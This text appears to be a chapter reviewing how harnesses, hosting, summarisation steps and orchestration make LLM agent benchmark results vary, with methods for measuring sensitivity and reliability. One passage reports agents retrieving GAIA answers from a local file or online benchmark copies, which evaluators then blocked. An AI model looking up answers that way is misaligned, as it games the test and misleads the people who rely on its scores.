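Many systems pass information in only one direction. One agent summarizes a long document, and a second agent makes a decision from the summary. In *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied this arrangement with 300 sections of quarterly reports and 297 transcripts of earnings calls from large US companies. GPT-5.4-mini reduced each document to 20 bullet points, about 4% of its length. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5 then judged whether the summary pointed to a falling, stable or rising share price over the next quarter, and made the same judgment from the full document.

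| | Quarterly reports | Earnings calls |
|---|---|---|
| Outlook changed after reading the same document again | 7.0% | 5.7% |
| Outlook changed after reading the summary instead | 31.5% | 24.9% |

These are averages over the two deciding models. For Gemini alone, *Flippin' heck* (Klement, 2026) gives higher rates of change when the model read the same document again, about 11% for reports and 9% for calls. The summary changed Gemini's outlook for 33.0% of reports and 23.9% of calls, roughly three times as often as a second reading did. The models gave an outlook based on a single document, and a move from "stable" to "rising" also counted as a change. Klement instead describes the outputs as buy, hold or sell recommendations and the changes as switches between buying and selling.

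Much of the problem is that the summaries leave out context. Caveats, comparisons and other context made up 25% of the facts in the quarterly reports but only 9% of those in the summaries. In one earnings call, Lockheed Martin's management described a missile-defence project as an opportunity it could not yet quantify, but one summary listed the project as a main source of new growth. Gemini's outlook was neutral when it was given the full transcript and positive when it was given that summary.

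Lee and colleagues tested this explanation by adding the missing facts back to summaries of quarterly reports that had changed the outlook. This restored the original outlook in 37% of cases, compared with 16% to 19% when they added the same number of boilerplate or randomly chosen facts.

The comparison with a second reading doesn't separate the loss of information from chance variation in the summaries. Two summaries by the same model might also lead to different outlooks, and the experiment didn't measure how often this happens. Summaries by different models led to different outlooks for about a quarter of the documents.

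Most of the variation in a multi-agent system's results can come from its first step. In *AI Financial Advice* (2026), one model gave households written advice and another turned it into amounts to spend and invest. Repeating only the second step produced about a tenth as much variation in spending as repeating both, and about a quarter as much in the share invested in stocks. Testing such a system by repeating only its last step would therefore greatly understate how much its results vary.

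### When a group corrects a difference

A majority vote can reduce the effect of a change if the agents answer independently. Suppose that each of three agents is right with probability p. One agent's answer affects the result only if exactly one of the other two is right, which has probability 2p(1 − p). If a new prompt raises the accuracy of one agent, or of all three, by a small amount d, the accuracy of the vote rises by about

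```
one agent changes:          2p(1 − p) × d
all three agents change:    6p(1 − p) × d
```

Suppose three agents answer independently, each is correct with probability p, and the team decides by majority vote. If a change in setup shifts one agent's accuracy by a small amount d, the team's accuracy shifts by 2p(1 − p)d. If the change shifts all three agents' accuracy by d, the team's accuracy shifts by about 6p(1 − p)d. With p = 0.7, these shifts are 0.42d and 1.26d. The vote always at least halves the effect of a change to one agent, but it amplifies a change shared by all three when p is between about 0.21 and 0.79. Developers often give every agent the same model and a similar prompt, so a poorly chosen format can affect the whole team at once.

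A debate also weakens this protection, because the agents no longer answer independently. In the experiments on speaking order, only the first answer in the first round was independent, and every later speaker could adopt its mistakes.

Checking helps more when the checker has information that the other agents lack or have lost. Lee and colleagues had an agent compare two summaries, look up the points on which they differed in the original document, and choose the better-supported summary. Telling the summarising models to preserve context reduced changes of outlook from 31.5% to 21.2% for reports and from 24.9% to 22.1% for calls. Adding the checker lowered the rates further, to 19.5% and 19.9%, but this additional gain was not statistically significant. The checker could only choose between two finished summaries, so it could not restore a fact missing from both.

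## Evidence from deployed agents, leaderboards and published papers

Outside controlled experiments, evidence about how setup and orchestration affect results comes from agents that companies run for real users, leaderboards that compare many systems, and published papers. This evidence covers far more systems than any single experiment, but the systems usually differ in several ways at once, so it is harder to tell which difference caused a result.

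### A documentation assistant that searches differently each time

In *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation*, Gupta, Bhatia and Li (2026) studied a deployed assistant that answers questions about software products. The agent decides what to search for in the documentation, how many searches to run at once and when to stop. They asked it 739 questions ten times each, with the same model, tools, documents and settings. Each question came with one documentation page that answers it.

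The agent found this page in 61.5% of all runs. Over ten attempts per question, it found the page every time for 50.9% of the questions, sometimes for 18.5% and never for 30.6%. Its success rate on the questions with mixed results was about 57%. As on SWE-bench Verified, the variation is concentrated in some of the tasks.

Finding the page is only a rough measure of success, because another page may also contain the answer. Gupta and colleagues therefore compared the answers too. A language model classified 24% of the pairs of answers to the same question (8,092 of 33,255) as conveying different answers, even though an automatic score for similarity of meaning averaged 0.90 out of 1. The table shows where the two runs in each of these pairs first differed.

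| First difference between the runs | Share of differing pairs |
|---|---|
| Choice of tools or document collections | 5.9% |
| Number of searches in the first round | 20.1% |
| Other differences in the searches | 23.8% |
| Reasoning text | 17.0% |
| Number of steps | 12.2% |
| Only the final answer | 18.0% |
| Other | 3.0% |

For example, when a user asked about administrative and usage reporting, one run began with four searches, including one about audit logs, while another began with three searches focused on administrative reports.

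Gupta and colleagues conclude that search planning is the main cause of inconsistency. The table is weaker evidence for this than it looks because, as in the Django repair, the first difference between two runs may not be what changed the outcome. The researchers excluded all pairs of runs with equivalent answers. If those pairs began with different numbers of searches about as often as the pairs with different answers, the number of searches would not explain why answers differ. The method also counts any difference in the number of searches, but it treats the content of two sets of searches as clearly different only if their wording has little in common.

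In 185 pairs of runs, the two answers contradicted each other even though the runs had followed the same steps and made nearly identical searches. In one run, the assistant said that production sandboxes (separate working copies of the software) cannot be reset. In another, it said they can be, "with caution".

### Updates that change an agent's behaviour

A deployed agent can also change because its developers update the harness. Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, tested 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, a coding agent from Alibaba. They ran every release with the same self-hosted Qwen model, so only the harness changed. Each release attempted 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks twice.

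Success rates ranged from 23% to 39%, with no significant trend over time, but average token use per task rose from about 391,000 in the first nine releases to about 668,000 in the latest ones. Releases that work for longer might have succeeded more often without the ten-minute limit on each task.

Ben Sghaier and colleagues attribute the changes in success to the harness, because two runs of the same release agreed on 87.7% of tasks. But in a test this small, disagreement on the other 12.3% implies a standard error of about 2.5 points for each release's average, so 35 equally good releases would typically span about 10 points. The observed range of 16 points is too wide for chance alone, so some releases probably did differ. It is much harder to say which ones, because the largest improvement reported between successive releases was 7 points, and chance would produce one or two changes of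 that size among 34 updates.

The increases in token use are clearer. Version 0.1.5 solved 26% of tasks, the same as the previous version, but used 52% more tokens. (The paper also gives this increase as 139%, but its token counts support the lower figure.) The update rewrote the search tools and changed how the harness presents tool results to the model. Both changes passed all the project's automated checks, as did every other change that the researchers linked to a regression. The project has more than 300 tests that check whether the software works, but none of them runs the agent on benchmark tasks or limits its token use.

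Anthropic had a similar problem with Claude Code in the spring of 2026. Users complained for weeks that its quality had dropped, and the company traced the complaints to three product changes. The model's weights had not changed, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026).

One change altered the default reasoning effort. Another, described in a passage Willison (2026) quotes from the company's report, was meant to save time when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. The harness was supposed to delete the model's older reasoning once, but a bug made it do so on every later turn, which made Claude seem forgetful and repetitive. The third change added a system prompt instruction to make Claude less wordy. Anthropic found that this instruction, together with other prompt changes, made Claude worse at coding, and removed it four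 days later.

Anthropic began investigating in early March but could not at first distinguish the complaints from normal variation in user feedback. Its own use of the product and its evaluations did not initially reproduce the problems. Each change affected different users at different times, which makes such faults hard to see in an average. A bug that lowers the success rate by 20 points in one session out of ten lowers the overall rate by only 2 points. The bug in resumed sessions would never appear in a benchmark that starts a new session for each task and finishes the task without a long pause.

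### Large gaps on leaderboards

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), from a team at Princeton University, runs models in several harnesses on the same infrastructure, though the team has paused adding new models. The paper that introduced HAL, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, covers 21,730 attempts by nine models on nine benchmarks.

The best-known gap between harnesses on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) is on the hard version of CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce scientific papers. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 77.78% in Claude Code, according to HAL's *Claude Code* page. In *The Harness Effect*, Vaughan (2026) reports that Opus scored 42% in a minimal harness. He attributes the entire gap of about 36 points to the harness.

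Other evidence makes that explanation doubtful. According to the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *CORE-Bench Hard* page, Claude Code's advantage over CORE-Agent, the leaderboard's original harness, was especially large after the team corrected grading errors by hand. In the later comparison by Nadgir and colleagues, Opus 4.5 solved 82.1% of 39 CORE-Bench tasks in CORE-Agent. The tasks, grading, model settings or harness may have changed between the two tests, so much of the original gap may not come from CORE-Agent's basic design. The model version also made a large difference, as the older Opus 4.1 scored 42.22% in Claude Code, about 36 points below Opus 4.5.

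Synopticon Research's *Harness Effect* (2026) collects 64 comparisons of the same model in two different harnesses, most of them from HAL. The largest gap, 48 points for OpenAI's o4-mini on a small version of SWE-bench Verified, is a poor guide to what a typical user should expect. The median gap is 15.6 points, which is too large to be mostly chance. If two single runs of 50 tasks had different outcomes on 13% to 30% of the tasks, the median gap between equally good harnesses would be only 3 to 5 points.

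These gaps don't show which part of a harness is responsible. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analysed HAL's results for 18 models and found the data too coarse to separate the effects of individual parts.

Leaderboards can also make their rankings look more certain than they are. The Terminal-Bench leaderboard contained 52,104 attempts when *terminal bench leaderboard rankings luck or skill* analysed it, but many were repeats of the same few tasks. Treating them all as independent produces margins of error half as wide as they should be. With the correct margins, many of the agents cannot be distinguished because the benchmark has too few tasks.

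The same analysis found that the scores of four models differed by 6 to 22 points depending on the harness, while Gemini 3 Pro was insensitive to it. It concludes that the harness can matter far more than replacing the second-ranked agent with the third-ranked one. However, neighbours in a ranking have similar scores by definition, so almost any other change will look large by comparison.

### Why scores for the same model differ

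The harness is one reason two organisations can publish different scores for the same model. Epoch AI reports that switching harnesses on SWE-bench Verified changed scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. It considers the choice of hosting company an even larger source of variation for open models, which many companies host.

Epoch AI ran several open models through different hosting companies on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions. Some companies rejected requests because of rate limits, returned empty or incomplete answers, or allowed shorter outputs than they advertised. In one case, the setting for reasoning effort never reached the hosting company's system, so the model performed equally well at its low, medium and high settings. Epoch AI counted a request as a wrong answer if it still failed after three retries, so its results measure the reliability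 of the service as well as the quality of the model's answers.

The interface through which a program connects to a model can also affect results. The AI company MiniMax reports a 23-point difference on a customer-service benchmark between its own interface and a widely used standard one. By contrast, when Epoch AI varied the prompt and temperature for OpenAI's gpt-oss on GPQA-Diamond, scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but the differences were not statistically significant.

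A leaderboard entry that names only the model and the harness leaves out all these details. Research papers can also mix up causes. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) points out that earlier studies of coding agents' behavior used different models for different agents, so their results don't show whether a difference came from the harness or the model.

### What published papers disclose

Deep reinforcement learning, in which neural networks learn by trial and error, had a similar problem before LLM agents became common. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning That Matters* (2018), Henderson and colleagues trained one algorithm ten times, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the sequence of random choices. They then split the runs into two groups of five, whose average results differed enough to look like they came from two different algorithms. Different implementations of the same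 algorithm also gave different results.

Machine-learning researchers later adopted a checklist for reporting details such as random seeds and hardware. It mainly covers model training, but an agent's results also depend on how people run the model afterwards.

Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, examined whether papers describe the agent setup. They had found two reports with SWE-bench Verified scores about ten points apart for what seemed to be the same model, and could not work out which to cite. They checked the papers that introduced eight agent benchmarks and four older benchmarks without agents for five kinds of information.

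| Category | What a paper should state |
|---|---|
| Benchmark | Version, selection of tasks and version of the grading program |
| Harness | Name and version, system prompt, tools, stopping rule and exact software environment |
| Use of the model | Model, serving software or service, sampling settings, seed, date and how attempts are combined |
| Cost | Tokens, tool calls, time and price |
| Failures | Number of failures of each type |

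A paper received 1 point in a category for full disclosure, 0.5 for partial disclosure and 0 for none. The average was 0.38 for the agent benchmarks and 0.66 for the older ones. None of the eight agent papers reported the cost of running the model or identified its software environment by a digest, a code that changes whenever the software does. Some gave only a label, which can later refer to different software.

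The averages are rough, because one person scored each paper once and some decisions were debatable. For instance, the original SWE-bench paper received 0 for its harness because its experiments prompted models directly for a solution, without an agent. Moghadasi and Ghaderi acknowledge that another auditor might have marked that category as not applicable, which would have raised the paper's score.

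*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) used a much larger sample, although most of it does not concern agents. The study identified 18,574 papers from 2022 to 2026 that tested language models in medicine, law, programming, education, science and other fields. It obtained readable full texts for 4,766 of them and used a language model to extract the details.

| Detail | Share of papers that disclosed it |
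|---|---|
| Prompting strategy | 71.9% |
| Whether reasoning was on, for models with a reasoning mode | 21.2% (111 of 524) |
| Date of the evaluation | 18.4% (877 of 4,757) |
| Tool use, for models that can use tools | 5.6% |
| Every applicable setting | 1.2% (36 of 3,052) |

The last row covers up to six settings, including whether a harness or several agents were used. The share of papers that disclosed all of them rose from 0.6% in 2023 to 3.0% in 2026. Some omissions may be harmless, since authors who gave a model no tools may not have thought to say so. But readers can't distinguish those papers from ones that used tools without reporting them.

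Gringras and Salahshoor also estimate the combined effect such settings could have. They start from Claude Opus 4.6's score of 80.8% on SWE-bench Verified, apply nine reductions for weaker models and simpler setups, and arrive at 9.9%. This figure is only illustrative, because just three of the nine reductions come from direct comparisons on the benchmark, and all three also involve a change of model. They also multiply the reductions as if they were independent, which they may not be.

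### Repeating a published study

In *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance*, Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025) tried to repeat published experiments. They began with 85 papers about language models, not only agents, from two software-engineering conferences in 2024.

| Stage | Papers |
|---|---|
| Examined | 85 |
| Used OpenAI's models | 69 |
| Appeared to provide complete code and data | 18 |
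| Complete enough to run | 5 |
| Fully reproduced | 0 |

The researchers repeatedly ran the code from the five remaining papers and counted a result as reproduced if the published value fell within the range of 95% of the new results. Two papers seemed partly reproducible, and three did not.

Most of the 85 papers dropped out before anyone could test their results, because they used other models or because their code and data were missing or incomplete. Missing materials were therefore a more common obstacle in this sample than variation in the models' output. The figures do not show that all 85 papers were wrong, and no successes in five attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 50%.

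Even complete code may not be enough to reproduce a result if the model has changed. A name such as "gpt-4o" can refer to a newer version after an update, often without notice to users. Moghadasi and Ghaderi point out that two papers written six months apart could therefore name the same model but test different versions. The date a model was tested would help readers identify the version, but fewer than one in five papers in Gringras and Salahshoor's sample gave it. Many authors wrote only "ChatGPT", so the auditors had to assume a version.

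OpenAI also offers model versions with a date in their name and promises not to change them in ways that affect their output. Angermeir and colleagues note that nobody has yet shown how well OpenAI keeps this promise. Once the company retires a dated version, outside researchers can no longer run it to replicate a result. They have to use a newer model, and if the result changes, they can't tell whether the original finding was unreliable or the new model behaves differently.

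Researchers can avoid this problem by using a model whose weights they can download and keep, as Ben Sghaier and colleagues did.

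## How to measure sensitivity

Suppose a team has a coding agent that solves about 34% of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and wants to know whether a tool for running tests would help. The team should state the change, the outcome and the setting, as in "With this model and harness, the tool raises the average success rate on these 500 tasks", because "The tool helps coding agents" is too vague to test. It should also decide in advance the smallest gain worth detecting, such as 2 percentage points.

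Ye and colleagues define the quantities that such a study estimates. Here θ is the original configuration, θ′ is the same configuration with one element changed, and Y is the outcome:

```
effect       =  average Y with θ′  −  average Y with θ
sensitivity  =  |effect|
```

A measured sensitivity is almost never exactly zero, even for an element that has no effect. With nine runs of each configuration and a between-run standard deviation of 1.5 points, the measured sensitivity of such an element would average about 0.6 points by chance. The team should therefore also publish the effect with its sign and a margin of error.

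### Choosing what to vary

The broader the claim, the more elements the team has to vary. Changing only the test tool is enough for a claim about one product, but a claim about test tools in general also requires testing several models, harnesses and wordings of the tool's description.

The number of games needed to test every combination grows quickly. The Prisoner's Dilemma experiment had three persona formats, three descriptions of the game and four ways of presenting its history, which makes 36 combinations. At 30 runs each, that would be 1,080 games per model. Changing one element at a time needs only eight configurations and 240 games, but it can't show whether, for example, the persona format matters more when the history is a table.

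More comparisons also produce more false alarms. If five elements have no effect and the team tests each at the 5% level, the chance of at least one significant result is 23%. Ye and colleagues use the Holm correction to reduce this risk. With five tests, the smallest p-value must be below 1% (5% divided by five), the next below 1.25% (5% divided by four), and so on until one misses its threshold.

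### How many runs

Bjarnason and colleagues derive the number of runs that each of two agents needs:

```
n = 2 × (z_(1−α/2) + z_(1−β))² × σ² / δ²
```

Here σ is the standard deviation between runs and δ is the smallest difference worth detecting. At a significance level of 5%, z_(1−α/2) is 1.96. For 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size δ, z_(1−β) is 0.84. With σ = 1.5 points and δ = 2 points, n is 8.8, so each agent needs 9 runs. Detecting a difference of 1 point takes 36 runs per agent.

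| Standard deviation between runs | To detect 1 point | To detect 2 points | To detect 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 points | 8 runs | 2 runs | 1 run |
| 1.5 points | 36 runs | 9 runs | 2 runs |
| 1.8 points | 51 runs | 13 runs | 3 runs |

The smallest run counts are too low because the formula treats σ as known, and a single run gives no estimate of σ. If the team estimates σ from the same data, it needs about 10 runs instead of 9. A pilot of ten runs leaves σ uncertain by about a quarter. Because the required number of runs depends on σ², it is uncertain by about half.

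Repeated runs can be expensive. The 21,730 attempts in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* cost about $40,000, or $1.84 each. At that price, running two agents nine times each on 500 tasks would cost about $17,000, and running them 36 times each would cost about $66,000. Prices vary widely between models, but detecting a difference half as large always costs four times as much.

### Comparing on the same tasks

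Both versions of the agent should attempt the same tasks, so that one doesn't get an easier set. For single runs, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, recommend McNemar's test, which uses only the tasks on which the two outcomes differ. If the first agent alone solves a tasks and the second alone solves b, the test statistic is

```
χ² = (|a − b| − 1)² / (a + b)
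```

A McNemar statistic (with continuity correction) above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. In the comparison of harnesses on SWE-Bench Pro V2, Inkling solved 66 tasks only in OpenCode and 18 only in Pi, which gives a statistic of 26.3. For GLM-5.3, the corresponding counts were 11 and 12, which gives 0.

With repeated runs, the team can calculate a 95% confidence interval for the difference. Suppose the agent averages 34.4% without the test tool and 37.0% with it, over nine runs each. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, the standard error of the difference is 1.5 × √(2/9) = 0.71 points, and the interval is 1.1 to 4.1 points. The tool probably helps on these tasks, but the gain could be smaller than the 2 points the team hoped for.

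Both this interval and the sample-size formula cover only variation between runs. They don't cover the choice of tasks, which matters if the team wants to make a claim about similar tasks elsewhere. For N tasks with T attempts each, Mustahsan and colleagues split the variance of an average score into two parts:

```
variance = σ_b² / N  +  σ_w² / (N × T)
```

The uncertainty in an average score comes from differences between tasks (σ_b²) and differences between attempts at the same task (σ_w²). Extra attempts at each task reduce only the second source. For example, GPT-5 with web search attempted 86 medium-difficulty GAIA questions 64 times each and averaged 54.2%. Even with 5,504 attempts, the margin of error was 9.3 points, because there were only 86 questions. Treating all the attempts as independent would have given a misleading margin of 1.3 points.

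On a fixed budget, adding tasks is better than adding attempts per task. If the variance between tasks (σ_b²) is five times the variance between attempts at the same task (σ_w²), 100 tasks with 4 attempts each give a standard error 68% lower than 10 tasks with 40 attempts each.

When two agents attempt the same tasks, the tasks' shared difficulty cancels out of the comparison, but the effect of a change may still differ between tasks. If the test tool raised the success rate by 22 points on half the tasks and lowered it by 18 on the other half, the average gain would be 2 points. Drawing a new sample of 500 tasks would add a standard error of about 0.9 points to that average. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) warns that an apparent difference between agents may be an interaction between agent and task, and that rankings can change with the difficulty mix, the computing environment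 and the judge.

A bootstrap can produce a confidence interval that accounts for the choice of tasks. The team draws 500 tasks at random from its 500, with repeats allowed, keeps all the runs for each drawn task, and recalculates the difference. The spread of the differences over thousands of such draws gives the interval.

### The intraclass correlation

The same two variances give a measure of consistency, the intraclass correlation (ICC):

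```
ICC = σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_w²)
```

The ICC is 1 if repeated attempts at a task always have the same outcome, as long as the agent solves some tasks and fails others. It is 0 if the agent has the same chance of success on every task. For example, suppose an agent attempts four tasks four times each and succeeds 4, 3, 1 and 0 times:

```
variance within each task: 0, 0.25, 0.25, 0      σ_w² = 0.125
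variance of the four success rates               0.208
minus the part due to chance, 0.125 / 4          σ_b² = 0.177
ICC = 0.177 / (0.177 + 0.125) = 0.59
```

Mustahsan and colleagues measured the ICC on GAIA and on 50 questions from FRAMES, a benchmark that requires combining facts from several documents. The table shows results for two models with web search and 64 attempts per question. The last column shows the chance that two attempts at the same question have different outcomes, calculated from the published variances.

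| Questions | Model | Accuracy | ICC | Two attempts disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA Level 1 | GPT-4o | 22.7% | 0.561 | 16% |
| GAIA Level 1 | GPT-5 | 62.3% | 0.774 | 11% |
| GAIA Level 2 | GPT-4o | 23.2% | 0.662 | 12% |
| GAIA Level 2 | GPT-5 | 54.2% | 0.745 | 13% |
| GAIA Level 3 | GPT-4o | 6.6% | 0.304 | 9% |
| GAIA Level 3 | GPT-5 | 44.2% | 0.629 | 19% |
| FRAMES | GPT-4o | 63.5% | 0.735 | 13% |
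| FRAMES | GPT-5 | 77.3% | 0.496 | 18% |

The ICC depends on the mix of tasks as well as on the agent, so it is easier to interpret alongside the rate at which repeated attempts disagree. Mustahsan and colleagues conclude that GPT-5 is much more consistent than GPT-4o on Level 3, the hardest GAIA questions, because its ICC is twice as high. Yet GPT-5's outcome changed between attempts about twice as often as GPT-4o's. GPT-4o failed almost every question, so its success rate differed little between questions, and a small amount of chance variation made up most of the total variation.

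This also weakens their advice to trust a gain in accuracy only if the ICC rises too. An agent that used to fail a task every time and now solves it half the time has improved, even though it has become less consistent.

They also report that the ICC settles after 8 to 16 attempts per question on Levels 1 and 2 and after about 32 on Level 3. Much of this dependence on the number of attempts comes from their formula, which leaves out the subtraction in the third line of the example and so overstates σ_b² when there are few attempts. For GPT-5 on Level 1, this error alone would make the ICC fall from about 0.80 with two attempts to 0.77 with 64, almost exactly what they found. With the subtraction, fewer attempts may be enough.

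### Twelve measures of reliability

The ICC covers only success and failure. Rabanser and colleagues propose a broader set of twelve measures, each scored from 0 to 1, where higher is better.

| Group | Measure | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Average of (2p − 1)² over tasks, where p is the share of attempts that succeed |
| | Action mix | 1 minus the average distance between runs in how often they use each action |
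| | Action order | 1 minus the average share of steps to edit to turn one run's sequence into another's |
| | Resources | Falls as cost, time and number of calls vary more, relative to their averages |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy with simulated tool failures, divided by normal accuracy |
| | Environment | The same, with changed data formats and tool interfaces |
| | Prompt | The same, with reworded tasks |
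| Predictability | Calibration | 1 minus the average gap between stated confidence and success rate |
| | Discrimination | Chance that a random success had higher stated confidence than a random failure |
| | Brier score | 1 minus the average squared gap between confidence and outcome |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks without a rule violation |
| | Harm | 1 minus the average severity of violations, on tasks that had any |

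The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and the Brier score. Safety stays separate because an average could hide a rare but catastrophic failure.

Rabanser and colleagues ran each of their 15 models five times on every task, at temperature 0 where the model allowed it. They also made tools fail with a probability of 20% and asked each agent to rate its confidence after finishing. They used only one harness per benchmark, so the scores don't show how sensitive an agent is to its harness.

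Their main finding is that reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of model releases, while accuracy rose steadily. The reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark, and barely visible on GAIA. Calibration and safety improved noticeably, but consistency did not.

"Slightly" is hard to judge because accuracy and the reliability score are on different scales, and many robustness scores were already close to 1. In the current results on Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, more accurate agents are generally more reliable, with a rank correlation of about 0.88, though the relationship is weaker for consistency. The next table groups the tracker's 15 agents by accuracy and averages their scores over both benchmarks.

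| Agents | Accuracy | Outcome | Action mix | Action order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four most accurate | 75–80% | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Seven in the middle | 47–71% | 0.68 | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| Four least accurate | 17–44% | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.70 |

More accurate agents hardly differ from the others in how consistently they choose and order their actions. Agents with middling accuracy have the least consistent outcomes, partly because of how outcome consistency is calculated. An agent that solves 17% of tasks can't score below about 0.44, while one that solves half of them can score 0. A high score can therefore mean that an agent fails every time.

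Consistency also depends on the benchmark. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists a consistency of 0.61 on one benchmark and 0.84 on the other. According to Princeton's *Consistency on GAIA*, the most consistent agent scored 0.72 for consistency but solved only 34.7% of tasks, while an agent that solved 74.7% scored 0.63.

The measures have needed corrections. An earlier formula, on Princeton's *Methodology* page, gave a task an outcome consistency of 0 whenever its results were mixed. Under the new formula, an agent that succeeds in four of five attempts at a task scores 0.36. Scores still depend on the number of attempts, so they aren't directly comparable when that number differs. With five attempts per task, an agent with a 50% chance of success on every task would average 0.2 instead of 0.

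The Princeton team also found that agents could get GAIA's answers from a file on their own machine or from copies of the benchmark online, and blocked access to both. An agent that looks up the answers would seem both accurate and consistent.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) combines consistency and robustness in a single score. Its benchmark tests models, not agents, on easy questions grouped into families of four related prompts. The top five models were right on 96% to 98% of single attempts, but their average fell to 85.8% when all four attempts in a family had to be right. If errors were independent, models with the same single-attempt accuracy would get 85% to 92% of families right, so repetition alone would account for most of the drop.

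### Which actions, and in what order

Two runs can use the same actions in a different order. Suppose one attempt at the Paginator task goes "search, read, edit, test" and another goes "search, edit, read, test". Each action makes up a quarter of both runs, so the action-mix score is 1. Turning one sequence into the other takes two changes, such as deleting "read" and inserting it later. Two changes out of four steps give an action-order score of 0.5.

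For the action mix, Rabanser and colleagues use the Jensen–Shannon distance, which compares each run's action frequencies, P and Q, with their average, M:

```
distance = √( ½ KL(P, M) + ½ KL(Q, M) )
KL(P, M) = sum of P(a) × log(P(a) / M(a)) over all actions a
```

They describe the results as "what but not when", because agents scored higher on action mix than on action order. On the tracker, the averages are 0.84 for action mix and 0.70 for action order. The gap doesn't measure reordering alone, since adding or replacing an action also changes the sequence. The two scores also use different kinds of distance, so equal values don't mean equal consistency.

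To find out whether a change in the setup affects an agent's behaviour, the team also has to allow for normal variation between runs. Raj, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency as a Testable Property*, do this by comparing similarity within and between two groups of runs:

```
difference =  average similarity among original runs
            + average similarity among changed runs
            − 2 × average similarity between the two groups
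```

If pairs of runs have an average similarity of 0.7 both within and between the groups, the difference is 0, however erratic the agent is. If the average similarity between the groups is 0.5 instead, the difference is 0.4. The method needs at least two runs of each version per task. Depending on the similarity measure, it can focus on the mix of actions or on their order.

Raj and colleagues also use an edit distance that weights late steps more heavily, because some early exploration is normal. A high value shows that runs still differ near the end, but the cause may lie much earlier, as in the Django repair.

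In tests, agents that coped well with reworded prompts could change their strategy completely when the task's structure changed. In one case, the agent had to fetch the problem description from a simulated issue tracker instead of finding it in the prompt. This is a design change because it adds a tool and extra steps, so a different strategy is not necessarily a fault.

Their separate test for consistent outputs is less useful because it checks only whether the average similarity is exactly 1. A single mismatch rules that out, so the average similarity itself is more informative than the test result.

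### What to publish with a score

Researchers have proposed several ways to show readers how a result depends on its setup. Three of them differ mainly in whether they require new experiments.

| Proposal | What it can reveal | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Harness Card | Two scores come from different harnesses | Writing it up, but no new runs |
| Two models in two harnesses | The better model depends on the harness | Runs of four combinations |
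| TRAILS and the Social Simulation Audit Card | A conclusion depends on an incidental choice in a simulation | Repeated runs for every alternative tested |

Zhang and colleagues want anyone who publishes an agent's score to include a Harness Card, which discloses how the harness builds the context, handles tool calls and checks the output, among other details. This would have helped the auditors who could not explain a ten-point gap between two published scores for what seemed to be the same model. But a card describes the intended setup, so it can miss faults such as the reasoning setting that never reached a hosting company's system. It also doesn't show how much the harness affects the score. Mustahsan and colleagues propose a complementary Evaluation Card, which records the number of attempts, the margin of error, the ICC and the scoring rules.

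Comparing two models in two harnesses is the smallest experiment that can measure whether the harness changes the gap between the models. If σ is 1.5 points, five runs of each combination are enough to detect an average harness effect of 2 points. That makes 20 runs, about as many as the 18 needed to compare two harnesses with a single model. Detecting a 2-point change in the gap between the models takes 18 runs of each combination, or 72 in total, which would cost about $66,000 on 500 tasks at the earlier price. With one run of each combination, the experiment could reliably detect a change in the gap only if it were about 8 points or more.

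The result also depends on which two harnesses the researchers choose. When Li and colleagues compared Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, switching from OpenHands to Pi changed the gap between the models by 38 points, but switching from openJiuwen to DeepSeek Harness changed it by only 5. A small difference in one experiment doesn't show that harnesses in general have little effect. Zhang and colleagues also accept comparisons that run all models in a single disclosed harness, but the resulting ranking applies only to that harness.

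TRAILS (Taxonomy for Robustness Audits In LLM Simulations) is Ye and colleagues' framework for checking simulations of social behaviour. It builds on the distinction between presentation changes and design changes. The framework and its Social Simulation Audit Card are meant to keep researchers from claiming more than they have tested. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, such an audit would have revealed the 75-point effect of the persona's format before anyone drew conclusions about how readily GPT-5.2 cooperates.

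An audit can find only the dependencies it tests. If researchers had varied only how they presented the game's history, they would have seen GPT-5.2's cooperation change by at most 6.2 points and might have concluded that the result was robust.

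## How to reduce sensitivity

A result is repeatable if running the same configuration again reproduces it. It is robust if reasonable alternatives, such as another wording or another harness, lead to much the same result. A remedy can make a result repeatable without making it any more robust, or the reverse.

An agent can be perfectly repeatable and useless. In *Replayable Financial Agents*, Khatchadourian (2026) tested agents on 50 synthetic compliance alerts, which they had to escalate, dismiss or investigate. One baseline, the model Granite 3.3, called no tools in any of its 400 runs, so it never looked up a customer. It still scored 100% for repeatability because all eight attempts at each alert ended in the same recorded decision.

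Repeatability also doesn't make a score more accurate. The ten runs of DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym at temperature 1.0 scored between 31.6% and 37.0%. Removing all randomness would reproduce one such score every time, but that score would be no closer to the agent's average of 34.4% than the score from an ordinary single run.

### Fixing the arithmetic

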